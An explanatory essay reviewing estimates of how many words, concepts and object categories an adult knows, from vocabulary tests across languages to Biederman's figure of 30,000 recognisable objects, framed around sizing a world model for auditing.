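# How many concepts and facts an adult human mind stores: the estimates and what they imply for auditing a world model

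## What can be counted in a memory, and in which units

Francis Galton discussed the size of long-term memory in 1879, and psychologists, linguists and neuroscientists have since estimated how much an adult knows. Their answers look impossible to reconcile. *How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) estimates that the average American 20-year-old knows 11,100 word families, each made up of a base word and the derived and compound words built on it. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that what a speaker has learned about English, including word meanings, amounts to about 12.5 million bits. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) reports an estimate of a little over a billion bits for everything a person retains from a lifetime of learning. *Artificial Stupidity* gives a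 figure of a hundred trillion bits, assuming one bit per synapse (the junction across which one brain cell signals to another), and other synapse-based estimates range from a tenth of that to ten times as much.

These figures measure different things. A count of word families measures vocabulary, but not memory for faces or birthdays. Multiplying the number of synapses by the bits per synapse estimates how much the tissue might hold, though it may actually hold very little.

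A world model is the internal store of concepts, facts and expectations that a mind or machine uses to predict its surroundings. Auditing one means checking what it contains and whether any of it is wrong or dangerous. How to do this depends on the size of the store, because an auditor can read all of ten thousand items but would have to sample a billion or use some other method. Thomas Landauer, the psychologist who made the billion-bit estimate, raised a related question in a passage that Merkle quotes, "How much would a robot need to know to match a person?"

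### Concepts, facts and long-term memory

A concept is a stored mental category that lets a person treat different things as the same kind. Someone with the concept of a chair can recognize a chair they have never seen before. A fact is a stored proposition relating concepts or individuals, such as "Paris is in France". The number of facts a person knows is hard to estimate from the number of concepts they have. A hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs, and a person might know several facts about one pair and none about another.

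Researchers often use words as a proxy for concepts because words are easy to list and test. In one calculation, Mollica and Piantadosi assume that 40,000 words and idioms correspond to 40,000 distinct concepts. But words and concepts don't match one to one. Brysbaert and colleagues estimate that about 5% of words, such as "sack" and "second", have unrelated meanings, so one word can cover two or more concepts. People can also distinguish many smells and textures they have no names for. As Mollica and Piantadosi acknowledge, there is also no accepted theory of what a concept contains. It is therefore unclear whether someone who knows only that a zither is some sort of musical instrument should be counted as having the concept of a zither.

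Concepts and facts both belong to long-term memory, which here means what a person retains for days to decades. Laboratory usage is broader, and *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (Finley, 2025) starts long-term memory at about twenty seconds. What a person is holding in mind right now is separate and much smaller, about four groups of information on current estimates. The patient known as HM, whose case *Memory* (2005) retells, could still hold information in mind after an operation for epilepsy, but he could no longer form new long-term memories and lived from moment to moment.

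Long-term memory includes general knowledge, such as knowing that Paris is in France, and memory of particular events, such as remembering one's first visit there. Psychologists call these semantic and episodic memory. Finley adds a third class, which can be observed only in performance and includes skills and conditioned responses. Vocabulary counts cover only semantic memory, and even estimates meant to cover all of memory tend to leave out skills. For example, Merkle points out that Landauer did not measure how many bits go into learning to ride a bicycle.

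The count also depends on the test used. Recognition means judging whether one knows a presented item or has met it before, while recall means producing the item unaided. Most people who could not name the capital of Mongolia would pick Ulaanbaatar from a list of four cities.

Two vocabulary studies that Brysbaert and colleagues review, both based on the same set of dictionary words, show how much the count can depend on how knowledge of a word is tested. Goulden, Nation and Read (1990) asked university graduates which words they knew and estimated an average of 17,200 base words. Milton and Treffers-Daller (2013) asked participants, mainly first-year students, to give a synonym or explanation for each word and estimated 9,800. Some of that gap probably comes from comparing graduates with first-years, but a stricter test should lower the count in any group. Brysbaert and colleagues also cite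 estimates that people can use less than half as many words as they understand.

New Zealand supplies a more lopsided case. People there who do not speak Māori hear and see a good deal of it, and on some tests they seem to "know" a very large number of Māori words. When the researchers behind *Assessing the size of non-Māori-speakers' active Māori lexicon* asked such people for definitions, they found just 70 words that the group could define at above-average rates. The rest of the knowledge appears to be real, in that it affects which letter strings strike people as Māori, but it is knowledge of word forms with no meanings attached. Whether to enter it in a count of concepts is a decision for the person counting. (It probably should not go in.)

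### Bits

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. Picking one item out of 16 takes 4 bits, because halving 16 four times leaves 1. In general, picking one of *N* equally likely alternatives takes log₂ *N* bits. A thousand separate choices from 16 take 4,000 bits, and a person who gets them all right from memory must have stored at least that much information.

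Mistakes lower the figure sharply. Suppose the person picks the right item only half the time and spreads the errors evenly over the other fifteen. Someone who hears an answer then has one bit of uncertainty about whether it is right and, in the half of cases where it is wrong, another log₂ 15 bits about which item was correct. On average, about 2.95 of the original 4 bits of uncertainty remain, so each choice demonstrates only about one bit of memory, and the thousand choices about a thousand bits. Blind guessing, which is right one time in sixteen, demonstrates no memory.

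A count of items doesn't convert to an amount of information at a fixed rate. Remembering a thousand pictures takes a thousand bits if the person only has to tell each from a single alternative, and ten thousand if the person has to find each among 1,024. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that the meanings of 40,000 words take anywhere from about half a million to 40 million bits, depending on what they assume a meaning to be. The number of bits also doesn't measure importance, since knowing which of two mushrooms is poisonous takes only one bit.

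Anyone quoting a figure in bits should say whether it describes what a person knows or what a brain could hold. Functional content is the information a person must hold to perform as measured, however the brain stores it. Hardware capacity is the most information the physical parts of the brain could hold, whether or not it is used. A large disk with one short letter on it has a lot of capacity and little content, and saving fifty copies of the letter fills more of the disk without adding content. Merkle argues that the brain is also highly redundant, so having a great many synapses does not show that all of them add to memory.

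The amount a person remembers was confused with the capacity to remember early on. Lawrence Hunter titled his response to the billion-bit figure *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), and Landauer (1988) titled his reply *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. An adult can have a modest amount stored and still have unlimited room for more. The psychology literature commonly states, and Finley repeats, that long-term memory is essentially unlimited, or limited only by how much a person can take in over a lifetime. That may well be true, but it concerns the room left over.

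### Three ways to make an estimate

The most direct way to estimate vocabulary is to test a sample of words and scale up. In 1946 G. W. Hartmann took 50 words at regular intervals from an unabridged Webster's dictionary of some 400,000 entries and asked 106 undergraduates what they meant. The students defined 26.9 of them on average, or 53.8%, which gives an estimate of about 215,000 entries. Brysbaert and colleagues, who describe the study, note that this total includes names, inflected forms, derived words and compounds. They compare it with the 9,800 found by Milton and Treffers-Daller, who also asked for meanings but used a list reduced to base words. Each of Hartmann's test words represented 8,000 entries, so one unusually easy or hard word could shift his estimate by up to 8,000.

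A bigger sample fixes the second problem, but the method can't fix the first, because the estimate can only be as good as the list. For vocabulary, researchers have dictionaries and can argue openly about which entries to include. There is no comparable list of everything a person has seen. The advantage of sampling is that each response concerns a specific item that a specific person either knew or didn't know.

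Other researchers estimate how much information people must have stored to perform as they do. Landauer drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and then took a test minutes or days later. Merkle explains that these experiments often compared people who had seen or heard the material with people who had not, so that good guesses would not count as memory, and that Landauer used the difference between their scores. Mollica and Piantadosi use the same logic, but most of their total does not come from memory tests. They estimate how uncertain a learner is about some part of English before learning it, subtract the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and treat the difference as the amount of information the learner must have stored.

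This approach is attractive because it requires neither a list of items nor a theory of the brain. But the result depends on what the researcher takes the alternatives to be. In the earlier example, a correct choice showed 4 bits because there were 16 items to choose from. If the tester had laid out 1,024, the same perfect memory would have shown 10 bits per choice, even though the person knew no more.

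The remaining approach is to count physical parts and multiply by what each might hold. This approach produces the synapse totals, which differ by a factor of roughly a hundred. Mollica and Piantadosi cite the lowest, ten trillion bits for the synapses of the cortex. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* gives about a thousand trillion bits, ten times the figure in *Artificial Stupidity*, mostly because it assumes more synapses. Neuroscientists do not know precisely how synapses encode information, so the number of bits per synapse is an assumption. Even if that number were known, the method would measure only hardware capacity, so it would give about the same figure for a small child as for a professor.

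### What counts as one item

Counting the items in a memory requires first deciding what one item is. In *How Big Is Human Memory, or on Being Just Useful Enough*, Yadin Dudai (1997) asked how many items all of a person's factual knowledge and personal memories would add up to. He thought the question itself was problematic because it is unclear what an item in long-term memory is, and he called the capacity of human memory "still an enigma".

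Even for words, the count depends on the unit. "Nomad", "nomadic", "nomadically" and "nomadism" are four lemmas (dictionary forms) but one word family. From the same test answers, Brysbaert and colleagues estimate that 20-year-olds know 42,000 lemmas or 11,100 word families. The smaller number is closer to what people store if they remember only the base word and work out the other forms when needed, while the larger is closer if they store each form separately. Most likely they do some of both.

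Events are even harder to count. A two-week holiday could be one memory, fourteen or several hundred. Finley also notes that people merge repeated events into a single representation. Two years of the same train journey to work may leave one composite memory, plus a separate one of the morning the train caught fire, and it is unclear what the correct count would be.

Measuring in bits avoids the problem of grouping. The digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 are four items to a child and one year to an adult, but a random four-digit code takes about 13.3 bits however it is grouped. This measure still relies on a deeper assumption, which Finley takes from the psychologists Koriat and Goldsmith and calls the storehouse metaphor. It treats memory as a space holding discrete elements and measures how complete the contents are. The alternative is to treat memory as a representation of the past and measure how much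 of what a person remembers actually happened. A witness could recall most of what happened but also much that didn't. An auditor has to consider both completeness and accuracy, because a count of what is stored doesn't show how much of it is false.

Dudai also worried that a test might measure only "the occasional ability to tap" memory and miss its capacity. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Richard Atkinson, a co-author, had memorised fixed sequences of adjectives in 1954 to run his doctoral experiments. Sixty-seven years later, his colleagues gave him two lists of those adjectives to learn, one of 12 words and one of 14, with half of each list in the original order and half scrambled. As each word appeared, he tried to name the next. Over 15 passes through the lists, he averaged 2.9 correct in the original order and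 1.6 in the scrambled order, and he reported no awareness that any of the words came from his dissertation.

The result comes from one man and two short lists, and Maxcey and colleagues call it anecdotal and say it could be chance. They also suspect, though they did not check, that he would have failed an ordinary recognition test for the old sequences. If the result is real and they are right about the recognition test, that test would have scored the sequences as forgotten when some trace of them remained, and counts based on recognition or recall will tend to be too low by an unknown amount.

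## Words: the Ghent vocabulary study

The figures of 42,000 lemmas and 11,100 word families for an American 20-year-old come from an online test that Brysbaert and colleagues ran at Ghent University in Belgium. The test required a list of English words, and no such list is complete. A collection of about a trillion words of web text contains 13.6 million different strings of characters, and the number was still rising when the collection ended. Many of these strings are names, foreign words or typing errors, so anyone making a list has to choose which strings to include.

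Brysbaert and colleagues chose words that a non-specialist might want to know. They drew on word-frequency lists and free spell-checker lists, keeping "aardwolf" and "zymurgy" but dropping "abactinal" and "zymome". They also excluded names and inflected forms, ending up with 61,800 lemmas. They agree that specialist words could roughly double the list, but they doubt that people would know many of them.

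### The test and the correction for guessing

Each participant saw 67 random words from the list mixed with 33 invented ones, and ticked the words they knew. The instructions warned that they would lose points for ticking an invented word. To correct for guessing, the researchers subtracted the share of invented words a person had ticked from the share of real ones. Someone who ticked 50 of the 67 real words and 1 of the 33 invented words scored 74.6% minus 3.0%, or about 71.6%. (The paper rounds 1/33 up to 0.033 and gives 71.3%.) That share of the whole list is about 44,000 lemmas.

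Plain subtraction penalizes people slightly too much for ticking invented words. Suppose a person knows a share *k* of the real words and ticks a share *g* of all the strings they don't know, real or invented. The share of real words they tick, *h*, is *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, so *k* = (*h* − *g*)/(1 − *g*). For the person above this gives 73.8%, which is about 1,400 lemmas more than subtraction gives. A bigger problem with both formulas is that they assume people are no more likely to tick a real word they don't know than an invented one, but people have often seen a real word without learning what it means.

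In all, 221,268 people completed 265,346 sessions. A few people took the test more than a hundred times, so the analysis used only each person's first three sessions. Each word still came up a few hundred times, and which words a person happened to see should hardly affect the medians.

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemmas, age 20 | 27,100 | 42,000 | 51,700 |
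| Lemmas, age 60 | 35,100 | 48,200 | 56,400 |
| Word families, age 20 | 6,100 | 11,100 | 14,900 |
| Word families, age 60 | 9,000 | 13,400 | 16,700 |

Sampling error affects individual scores more. For someone who knows 68% of the list, a sample of 67 words has a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points, or 3,500 lemmas. Some of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles is therefore noise, and people probably differ less than the table shows.

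The median 60-year-old knows 6,200 more lemmas than the median 20-year-old, or about one new lemma every two days for forty years. But the study compared different people at each age, and 60-year-olds who volunteer for a vocabulary test may like words more than most. Still, we would expect some growth, since older people have had longer to come across rare words.

### Lemmas and word families

To count word families, Brysbaert and colleagues grouped the lemmas as aggressively as they reasonably could. They put derived words with their base word and split compounds into their parts. Compounds whose parts did not explain their meaning, such as "honeymoon", kept their own entries. This reduced the 61,800 lemmas to 18,269 families.

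The argument for counting word families is that a person who knows one member can understand much of the rest without learning each word separately. Anyone who learns what "diazotize" means will understand "diazotization" the first time they see it. The smaller count also implies a more plausible rate of learning. To know 11,100 families by the age of 20, a child has to learn about 1.7 a day from the age of two. If every inflected form counted separately, the total would be about 71,400, or nearly eleven a day.

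The 20-year-olds knew 68.0% of the lemmas but only 60.8% of the base words, because well-known words tend to have large families. The list has 325 lemmas that include "man", such as "repairman" and "congressman", but only four in the family of "foramen", an opening in a bone. Someone who knows the first family but not the second would know 325 of the 329 lemmas but only one of the two base words.

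Deciding which words belong to the same family is partly subjective. "Move" and "motion" could be one family or two, and so could "abbey" and "abbot". With less strict grouping, the same list would yield 20,000 or even 25,000 families. Stoeckel, McLean and Nation (2020) list three sources of error in vocabulary tests: crediting people with a whole family because they know one word, guessing, and small samples of words.

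### Why earlier answers ran from 9,800 to 215,000

Hartmann's estimate of 215,000 words, the highest of the earlier estimates, is 53.8% of the 400,000 entries in an unabridged Webster's. The arithmetic is correct, but there is a problem with the 400,000 figure.

Such a total includes many entries that should not count for this purpose, as a later edition of the same dictionary shows. Webster's Third has about 267,000 entries, excluding inflected forms. Some 19,000 of these are names and 40,000 repeat a spelling already listed, which leaves 208,000. Only 54,000 of those are base words, according to *How large can a receptive vocabulary be?* (Goulden, Nation and Read, 1990). If Hartmann's students had known 53.8% of those base words, they would have scored about 29,000.

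With only 50 test words, his 95% margin of error could also be as much as 55,000 entries in either direction. He picked words by their position on the page, which favours words with long entries, mostly common ones. Nation (1993), in *Using dictionaries to estimate vocabulary size*, concluded that most published estimates were misleading because researchers had not sampled dictionaries properly.

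Time magazine reported another huge estimate like Hartmann's. A Dr. Seashore's multiple-choice test put the average college student's vocabulary at 176,000 words, of which Seashore classed only 62,000 as "basic". It is hard to see how anyone could come across that many words, let alone learn them. People speak about 16,000 words a day. Brysbaert and colleagues calculate that someone who got all their language from conversation, and heard as many words as they spoke, would have come across about 84,000 different word forms by the age of 20. Someone who read quickly for sixteen hours a day would have come across 292,000, including names and misspellings.

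The lowest estimates depend more on the choice of test than on the choice of word list. *How large can a receptive vocabulary be?* reports an average of 17,200 base words for 20 graduates, who ticked the words they knew and whose individual estimates ranged from 13,200 to 20,700. As a partial check, they explained the five rarest words they had ticked and then looked up the answers. Milton and Treffers-Daller (2013), in *Vocabulary size revisited*, took their words from the same test but asked 178 British undergraduates to explain every word they claimed to know, and marked the answers themselves. Each of 50 words represented 500 of the 25,000 most frequent word families, and each of another 221 represented 100 rarer families. The 151 students who spoke only English averaged 9,800.

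Some students were confident in wrong answers, explaining "nubile" as quick on one's feet, "anamnestic" as a snake, and "hostile" as "make welcome". Students gave an average of 4.2 wrong explanations each, which Milton and Treffers-Daller estimate is equivalent to perhaps 2,000 word families. That accounts for only about a quarter of the gap between the two averages. Students may also have avoided claiming to know words they weren't sure they could explain, and the comparison of first-years with graduates accounts for an unknown part of the rest.

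Brysbaert and colleagues review two American studies whose estimates differ in a similar way. Both used a list of useful words from the Oxford American Dictionary. The estimate was 17,000 words when students rated their own knowledge, but 12,000 when they answered multiple-choice questions about meaning, even though guessing can raise multiple-choice scores.

### Longer lists, larger vocabularies

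Researchers have since made similar estimates in other languages, and most are higher than 42,000. The highest is from Germany. In *How many words do children know?*, Segbers and Schroeder started with 117,000 lemmas from 500 children's books. They used these to simulate 70,000 vocabularies of known sizes, with common words more likely to be included. They scored each simulated vocabulary on a vocabulary test, counting a word as known if the vocabulary contained it. This showed what score to expect from a vocabulary of any given size. They then gave the test to real people and used the scores to estimate their vocabulary sizes. The estimates for thirty adults aged 18 to 25 averaged about 73,600 lemmas.

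Thirty people is a small group, and the method assumes that people learn words roughly in line with how often the words occur in children's books. Almost half the lemmas in the collection occur only once, so the frequencies are least reliable for rare words, which distinguish one adult's vocabulary from another's. Nearly 12,000 of the 73,600 belong to a leftover class that includes names.

Many German compounds are single words, such as "Bahnhof" (train station), and this explains part of the difference from English. But about 33,000 of the German lemmas can't be split into smaller meaningful parts. Brysbaert and colleagues compare these with their own 11,100 base words. They note that compounding shouldn't affect the German number, and they don't explain the difference.

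Blahuš, Jakubíček and colleagues (2025) made the Czech estimate as part of a dictionary project, in *Vocabulary Size of Czech Native Speakers*. They took the 100,000 most frequent headwords in a collection of web text and had native speakers mark which ones were ordinary Czech words they knew. Seven people judged each sampled batch. After mistakes were removed, the average person accepted 57.15%, or at least 57,000 headwords. This percentage is an unweighted average of four frequency bands, which ranged from 15,000 to 35,000 words. Weighting the bands by size lowers the total to about 55,800.

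Studies of Lithuanian speakers produced similar estimates. Andriuškevičiūtė and Vilkienė (2019), in *Vocabulary size of an adult Lithuanian native speaker*, tested 132 people and estimated about 57,500 words for a group with an average age of 22 and 60,800 for a group averaging 49. Miškinytė and Vilkienė (2020), in *The Size of the Native Lithuanian Vocabulary of the 11th Grade Students*, found 50,000 to 52,800 lemmas for 11th-grade pupils. Some linguists conclude from such results that adults know about the same number of words whatever their language. This is reasonable when the results are compared with the old range of 9,800 to 215,000, but the lengths of the word lists make it less convincing.

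Catalan has the lowest total. *Prevalence norms for 40,777 Catalan words* gives about 22,000 words for 18-year-olds and over 28,000 for 75-year-olds. These totals are about half the American ones, presumably in part because the Catalan list was a third shorter. The 18-year-olds scored 56% on it. A class at the University of Pennsylvania rated samples of the 78,984 headwords in a Merriam-Webster dictionary, and the median student was sure of knowing about 60%.

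| Study | Speakers | Words on the list | Share known | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prevalence norms for 40,777 Catalan words* | Catalan, age 18 | 40,777 | 56% | 22,000 |
| Brysbaert and colleagues | American English, age 20 | 61,800 | 68% | 42,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | English, one university class | 78,984 | 60% | 47,500 |
| Blahuš and colleagues | Czech, mostly students in their 20s | 100,000 | 57% | 57,000 |
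| Segbers and Schroeder | German, ages 18 to 25 | 117,000 | 63% | 73,600 |

The share known barely changes while the list nearly triples in length, so longer lists give higher totals. Differences between the languages and the tests could explain some of this, but the Czech data also suggest that list length matters within a single language. People correctly accepted about 30% of the headwords even in the rarest band, ranks 80,001 to 100,000, and Blahuš and colleagues infer that a list of 150,000 would have produced a higher total. This is evidence against the Ghent team's view that a longer list would change little, and 42,000 is probably too low as a count of the English words people recognize. It is hard to say how much too low. The Pennsylvania list is 28% longer than the Ghent list, but its total was only 13% higher.

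The newest English figures, from myvocab.info's *Vocabulary Size of English Speakers*, cover 29,000 native speakers who took a 40-question online test. In the October 2026 version, the median was 16,000 word families at age 22, and adults over 35 averaged 20,300. The second number is larger than the whole Ghent list of 18,269 families, so the two projects must count families differently. Myvocab.info follows a scheme in which English has at least 28,000 families. Grigory Golovin, who wrote the paper, warns readers not to compare its results with those of other tests.

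### From words to concepts

Converting 42,000 lemmas into a number of concepts first requires settling what it means to "know" a word. The Ghent test did not ask anyone what a word meant, and Brysbaert and colleagues accept that a person could get a word right by knowing only that it exists. New Zealanders who recognize Māori words without understanding them show how extensive that kind of knowledge can be.

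Stricter tests give a rough idea of the correction. Milton and Treffers-Daller cite a study in which students said they knew 16,785 words but could define 14,076 (84%). In their own study, the average on the stricter test was 57% of the average on the more lenient version. Applying these percentages to 42,000 lemmas leaves about 24,000 to 35,000 with a meaning attached. This estimate is crude because the percentages come from different people and word lists. Norbert Schmitt also finds that depth of knowledge lags behind vocabulary size mainly for rarer words and for people with large vocabularies, so the loss won't be even across the list.

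A few of the words that people can explain add no new concept. "Nomadically", for example, adds little to "nomad". But a repairman and a congressman are different kinds of person, and the family count includes them only under "repair", "congress" and "man". So the lemma count overstates the number of concepts, and the family count understates it. Whether people can use a word matters less here, because a person who understands "zither" has the concept even if the word never comes to mind.

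The list also leaves out phrases, though English speakers know many whose meaning doesn't follow from the words, such as "kick the bucket". Researchers have found 505 such expressions among the 5,000 most frequent items in English. Brysbaert and colleagues therefore add 10%, or 4,200 expressions, to the 20-year-old's total. The linguist Ray Jackendoff is often cited for a much higher figure of 25,000 idioms, but that is a count for the English language, and an individual speaker presumably knows only some of them. Even adding all 25,000 would keep the total in the tens of thousands, at 67,000. Many idioms also name a concept the speaker already has, as "kick the bucket" does with dying.

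Words with several meanings add less. 5% of words have unrelated meanings, so a person who knows 42,000 lemmas and both meanings of each such word would have about 2,100 extra concepts.

Names could add more, but nobody has counted them well. Brysbaert and colleagues guess that a person knows thousands or tens of thousands. They gave Dutch speakers a similar test on the names of fiction writers and found that few people knew more than 500 of the 15,000 listed. A name usually stands for one person or place, so names, like faces, should count as knowledge of individuals rather than as concepts.

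Specialist words are harder to dismiss. Westbury (2017), in *On How Many Words We Know*, describes an argument by Michael Ramscar and colleagues that a small sample of words can't measure an adult's vocabulary accurately. People with a similar education share a core of common words, but the rare words they know depend on their work and interests. A musician knows many words that a physician doesn't, and vice versa. A test that covered everyone's rare words would need tens of thousands of items, and any one person would fail most of them.

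This is a good objection to individual scores but a weaker one to the Ghent medians, because a random sample from a fixed list is as likely to include a musician's words as a physician's, and the errors largely cancel over thousands of people. But a sample can't include words that were never on the list. Brysbaert and colleagues dropped many names of plants, insects and chemicals because most people don't know them. Yet most people know some specialist vocabulary. Blahuš and colleagues imagine mushroom experts who know thousands more words than average, many of them species names and adjectives for flesh and gills. For nearly everyone, a list built for the general reader will miss some of the words they know, and these missing words usually do stand for concepts.

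### Whether two people mean the same thing by a word

Counting the words people know assumes that "finch" is the same concept for everyone. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tested this assumption with 1,799 people online. Each person was assigned one animal or one American politician and answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question came up twice, and people gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they were not choosing at random.

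The researchers then grouped people by their answers. Their statistical model adds a group only if doing so explains the answers well enough to justify the extra complexity, and it allows for people's inconsistency between the two rounds. With up to 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Marti and colleagues then used ecologists' formula for estimating unseen species to estimate how many groups a larger sample would reveal, and got totals as high as 50.

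Some groups were much larger than others, so a more useful number is the chance that two random people fall into the same group. This ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals, depending on the word, and from 13% to 33% for politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people said whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, produced similar numbers of groups.

It is debatable whether the groups hold different concepts. In the second experiment, most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Two people who disagree about that would still point to the same animals at the zoo. They may also mean different things by "graceful", as Marti and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers regard their numbers as low because more questions would uncover more differences. But the number of variants depends on how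 small a difference one counts. With enough questions, everyone would end up in a group of one, because no two people have the same memories of seals.

A list of shared words is therefore a poor guide to what any particular person has stored under them. The size of one person's vocabulary is unaffected, since each person has a single concept of a finch whichever group they belong to. People are also bad at noticing these differences. Marti and colleagues asked participants to guess how many others would give the same answer as they did, and the typical guess was about two-thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave.

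## Kinds of object: Biederman's figure of thirty thousand

A vocabulary count leaves out anything a person recognizes by sight but has no word for. It also counts "lamp" once, however many shapes of lamp the person knows. In *Recognition-by-Components* (1987), the psychologist Irving Biederman estimated that people can readily tell apart 30,000 objects by sight. He took a rough count of common object categories, drawn partly from a dictionary, then doubled it and multiplied the result by an assumed factor of ten.

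### Basic-level categories

The same object can be a piece of furniture, a chair and a kitchen chair, but people usually just call it a chair. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, called this the basic level. They argued that it reflects the structure of the world as well as how people talk about it. Animals with feathers usually have wings, and things that look like chairs are usually good for sitting on. Basic-level categories follow these clusters of attributes most closely.

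Their argument uses cue validity, the probability that something with a given attribute belongs to a given category. A category's score is the sum of the cue validities of the attributes its members share. Furniture scores low because tables, lamps and chairs share few attributes. Kitchen chairs share many, including seats and backs, but they also score low because most things with a seat and a back are other kinds of chair. Chairs score highest because they share many attributes that few other things have.

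To test this, Rosch and colleagues took 90 object names from nine groups, such as tools and clothing, and asked 200 students to list attributes. Each student saw nine names, all at the same level of generality. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted only if at least six of them listed it. Other experiments compared the movements people make when using objects, measured the overlap between objects' outlines, and tested whether people could identify an outline averaged from several objects. On all four measures, the basic level was the broadest level at which the members of a category were still alike. Children also first name things at this level.

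The basic level is harder to identify for living things. Rosch and colleagues designed their experiments with maple, trout and cardinal at the same level as chair, but many people would just call a cardinal a bird. The choice greatly affects a count, since "bird" could be one category or several hundred.

### How Biederman reached 30,000

Biederman had three sources for the number of common basic-level categories. One was several linguists and cognitive psychologists, who guessed between 300 and 1,000. Another was the vocabulary of six-year-olds, who can name most of the objects they see. They know fewer than 10,000 words, about 10% of them nouns for concrete, countable things, which implies fewer than 1,000 categories.

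Finally, he went through 30 pages of a Webster's dictionary and counted the nouns for objects that people could readily identify, leaving out any that were a narrower kind of something else. He excluded "wood thrush" because people can't readily tell one from a sparrow, but included "penguin" and "ostrich", along with borderline cases. He found an average of 1.4 such nouns per page, which he scaled up to about 1,600 for the 1,200-page dictionary.

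Biederman thought the dictionary count was probably the most defensible of the three, but it comes from only about 42 nouns. If such nouns are scattered randomly through the dictionary, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 500 categories. He alone judged which nouns to include. In the main text he puts the number at "less than 1,500", slightly below his dictionary count. He then doubles it to 3,000 to allow for mistakes and for categories that only some people have.

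Biederman next estimated how many shapes each category contains. In his theory, people recognize an object from its parts and their arrangement, so a category whose members are built differently needs several descriptions. Elephants and giraffes need only one or a few, but dogs need more because people have bred them into so many forms. Cups come in a few shapes and lamps in perhaps 15 or more. Biederman assumed an average of ten, which he called liberal, so 3,000 categories give 30,000 objects.

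Biederman checked the figure of 30,000 against how fast people would have to learn. Knowing 30,000 objects by the age of 18 means learning about 4.5 a day from birth, close to the fastest rate at which young children were thought to learn words. If a six-year-old already knew them all, the rate would be 13.5 a day, or about one every waking hour. He concluded that 30,000 was probably on the high side.

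This check is weak. The Ghent figure of 42,000 lemmas at age 20 works out to 6.4 a day from age two, although many of those are derived words that take little learning. People may also learn much faster by looking at things than by hearing words, since participants in memory experiments recognize thousands of pictures they saw only once.

### Why the number was meant to be too high

Biederman wanted to show that people could recognize every object they know with a very small set of parts. He proposed 36, which he called geons. They are simple volumes, such as bricks, cylinders, wedges and cones, that people can tell apart from almost any angle. A mug is a cylinder with a curved handle on its side, and a pail has the same two parts with the handle across the top. Because 36 parts might not give enough combinations, a fair test of the theory needed a generous estimate of how many objects people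 know.

The 36 geons can form 36 × 36 = 1,296 ordered pairs. Biederman then counted the ways of joining a pair. One part can be larger than the other, smaller or about the same size, which gives three options. It can be above, below or beside the other, which he counted as 2.4 options because this relation applies to only about 80% of objects. Three other choices, about where and on which surfaces the parts meet, have two options each. Multiplying these gives 3 × 2.4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 57.6 arrangements per pair, or about 74,600 possible objects with two parts. Adding a third geon multiplies this by 36 × 57.6, giving about 154 million possible objects.

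By this arithmetic, 30,000 known objects would be about one in 5,000 of the three-part combinations. Biederman pointed out that even 90,000 would be less than 0.1% of them. If known objects are spread fairly evenly over the combinations, two or three parts should be enough to identify most objects. This conclusion needed only an upper limit on the number of objects, so Biederman had no reason to work out a best estimate.

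### Varying the factors

People who quote the figure as a measure of what adults know do need a best estimate. The table shows how the total changes with the two factors.

| Categories | 3 shapes each | 6 shapes each | 10 shapes each | 20 shapes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 18,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

The largest total in the table is 13 times the smallest, but it is still below the number of two-part combinations, so Biederman's argument holds for every total.

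The number of shapes per category is the less certain factor, and ten looks high given Biederman's own examples. Suppose a third of categories are natural kinds with two shapes each. The man-made categories would then have to average 14 shapes for the overall average to be ten, so nearly all of them would have to be about as varied as lamps. If they averaged eight, the overall average would be six, and the total would be about 9,000 without doubling the number of categories. A reasonable guess is between 5,000 and 20,000, but this range is weakly supported because Biederman did not sample categories and count their shapes.

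These totals are also counts of shapes, and several shapes can belong to one concept. A person who can recognize fifteen shapes of lamp may have one concept for all of them, or a few, such as desk lamp and floor lamp. The number of categories, 1,500 to 3,000, is closer to a count of concepts. It leaves out kinds that most people can't tell apart at a glance, such as a birdwatcher's concept of a wood thrush. Most of the included categories have names, so adding them to a vocabulary total would count those concepts twice.

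### Perona's objection and the problem with counting directly

Pietro Perona, who worked on computer vision at Caltech, raised a different problem in his talk *How Many Categories Can you Recognize?* (2006). He called Biederman's figures the best available, but noted that they were indirect because they came from counting words in a dictionary. People can recognize things they have no word for, and dictionaries list things that most people wouldn't recognize. The objection applies only to the number of categories, the better supported of the two factors, because the ten shapes per category didn't come from a dictionary or any other count.

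Perona promised a direct method that would also show how often people encounter each kind of object. The talk's abstract gives no result. Eight years later, *SUN Database* (Xiao, Ehinger and colleagues, 2014) still described counting the categories of visual objects as an open problem.

Xiao and colleagues tried something similar for places, and their attempt shows why direct counts are difficult. Every 30 minutes, seven people, including two of the researchers, wrote down what kind of place they were in. Over 284 hours they made nearly 570 entries and recorded 54 kinds. The researchers had already compiled a list of 908 kinds of place from WordNet, an electronic English dictionary that groups words by meaning. All 54 were on the list, which is some evidence that a dictionary includes most common kinds. But most of the list never appeared in the diaries, including places that people know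 well and seldom visit, such as corn fields.

People spent time in each kind of place roughly in inverse proportion to its rank, so the second most common kind took up about half as much time as the most common, and the tenth about a tenth as much. The objects in the researchers' photographs followed a similar pattern. If 30,000 kinds of object followed it exactly, the rarest would turn up about once in 330,000 sightings. A direct count would need either a huge number of observations or an assumption about how many rare kinds remain unseen, and the total would depend heavily on that assumption.

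### Later lists of objects

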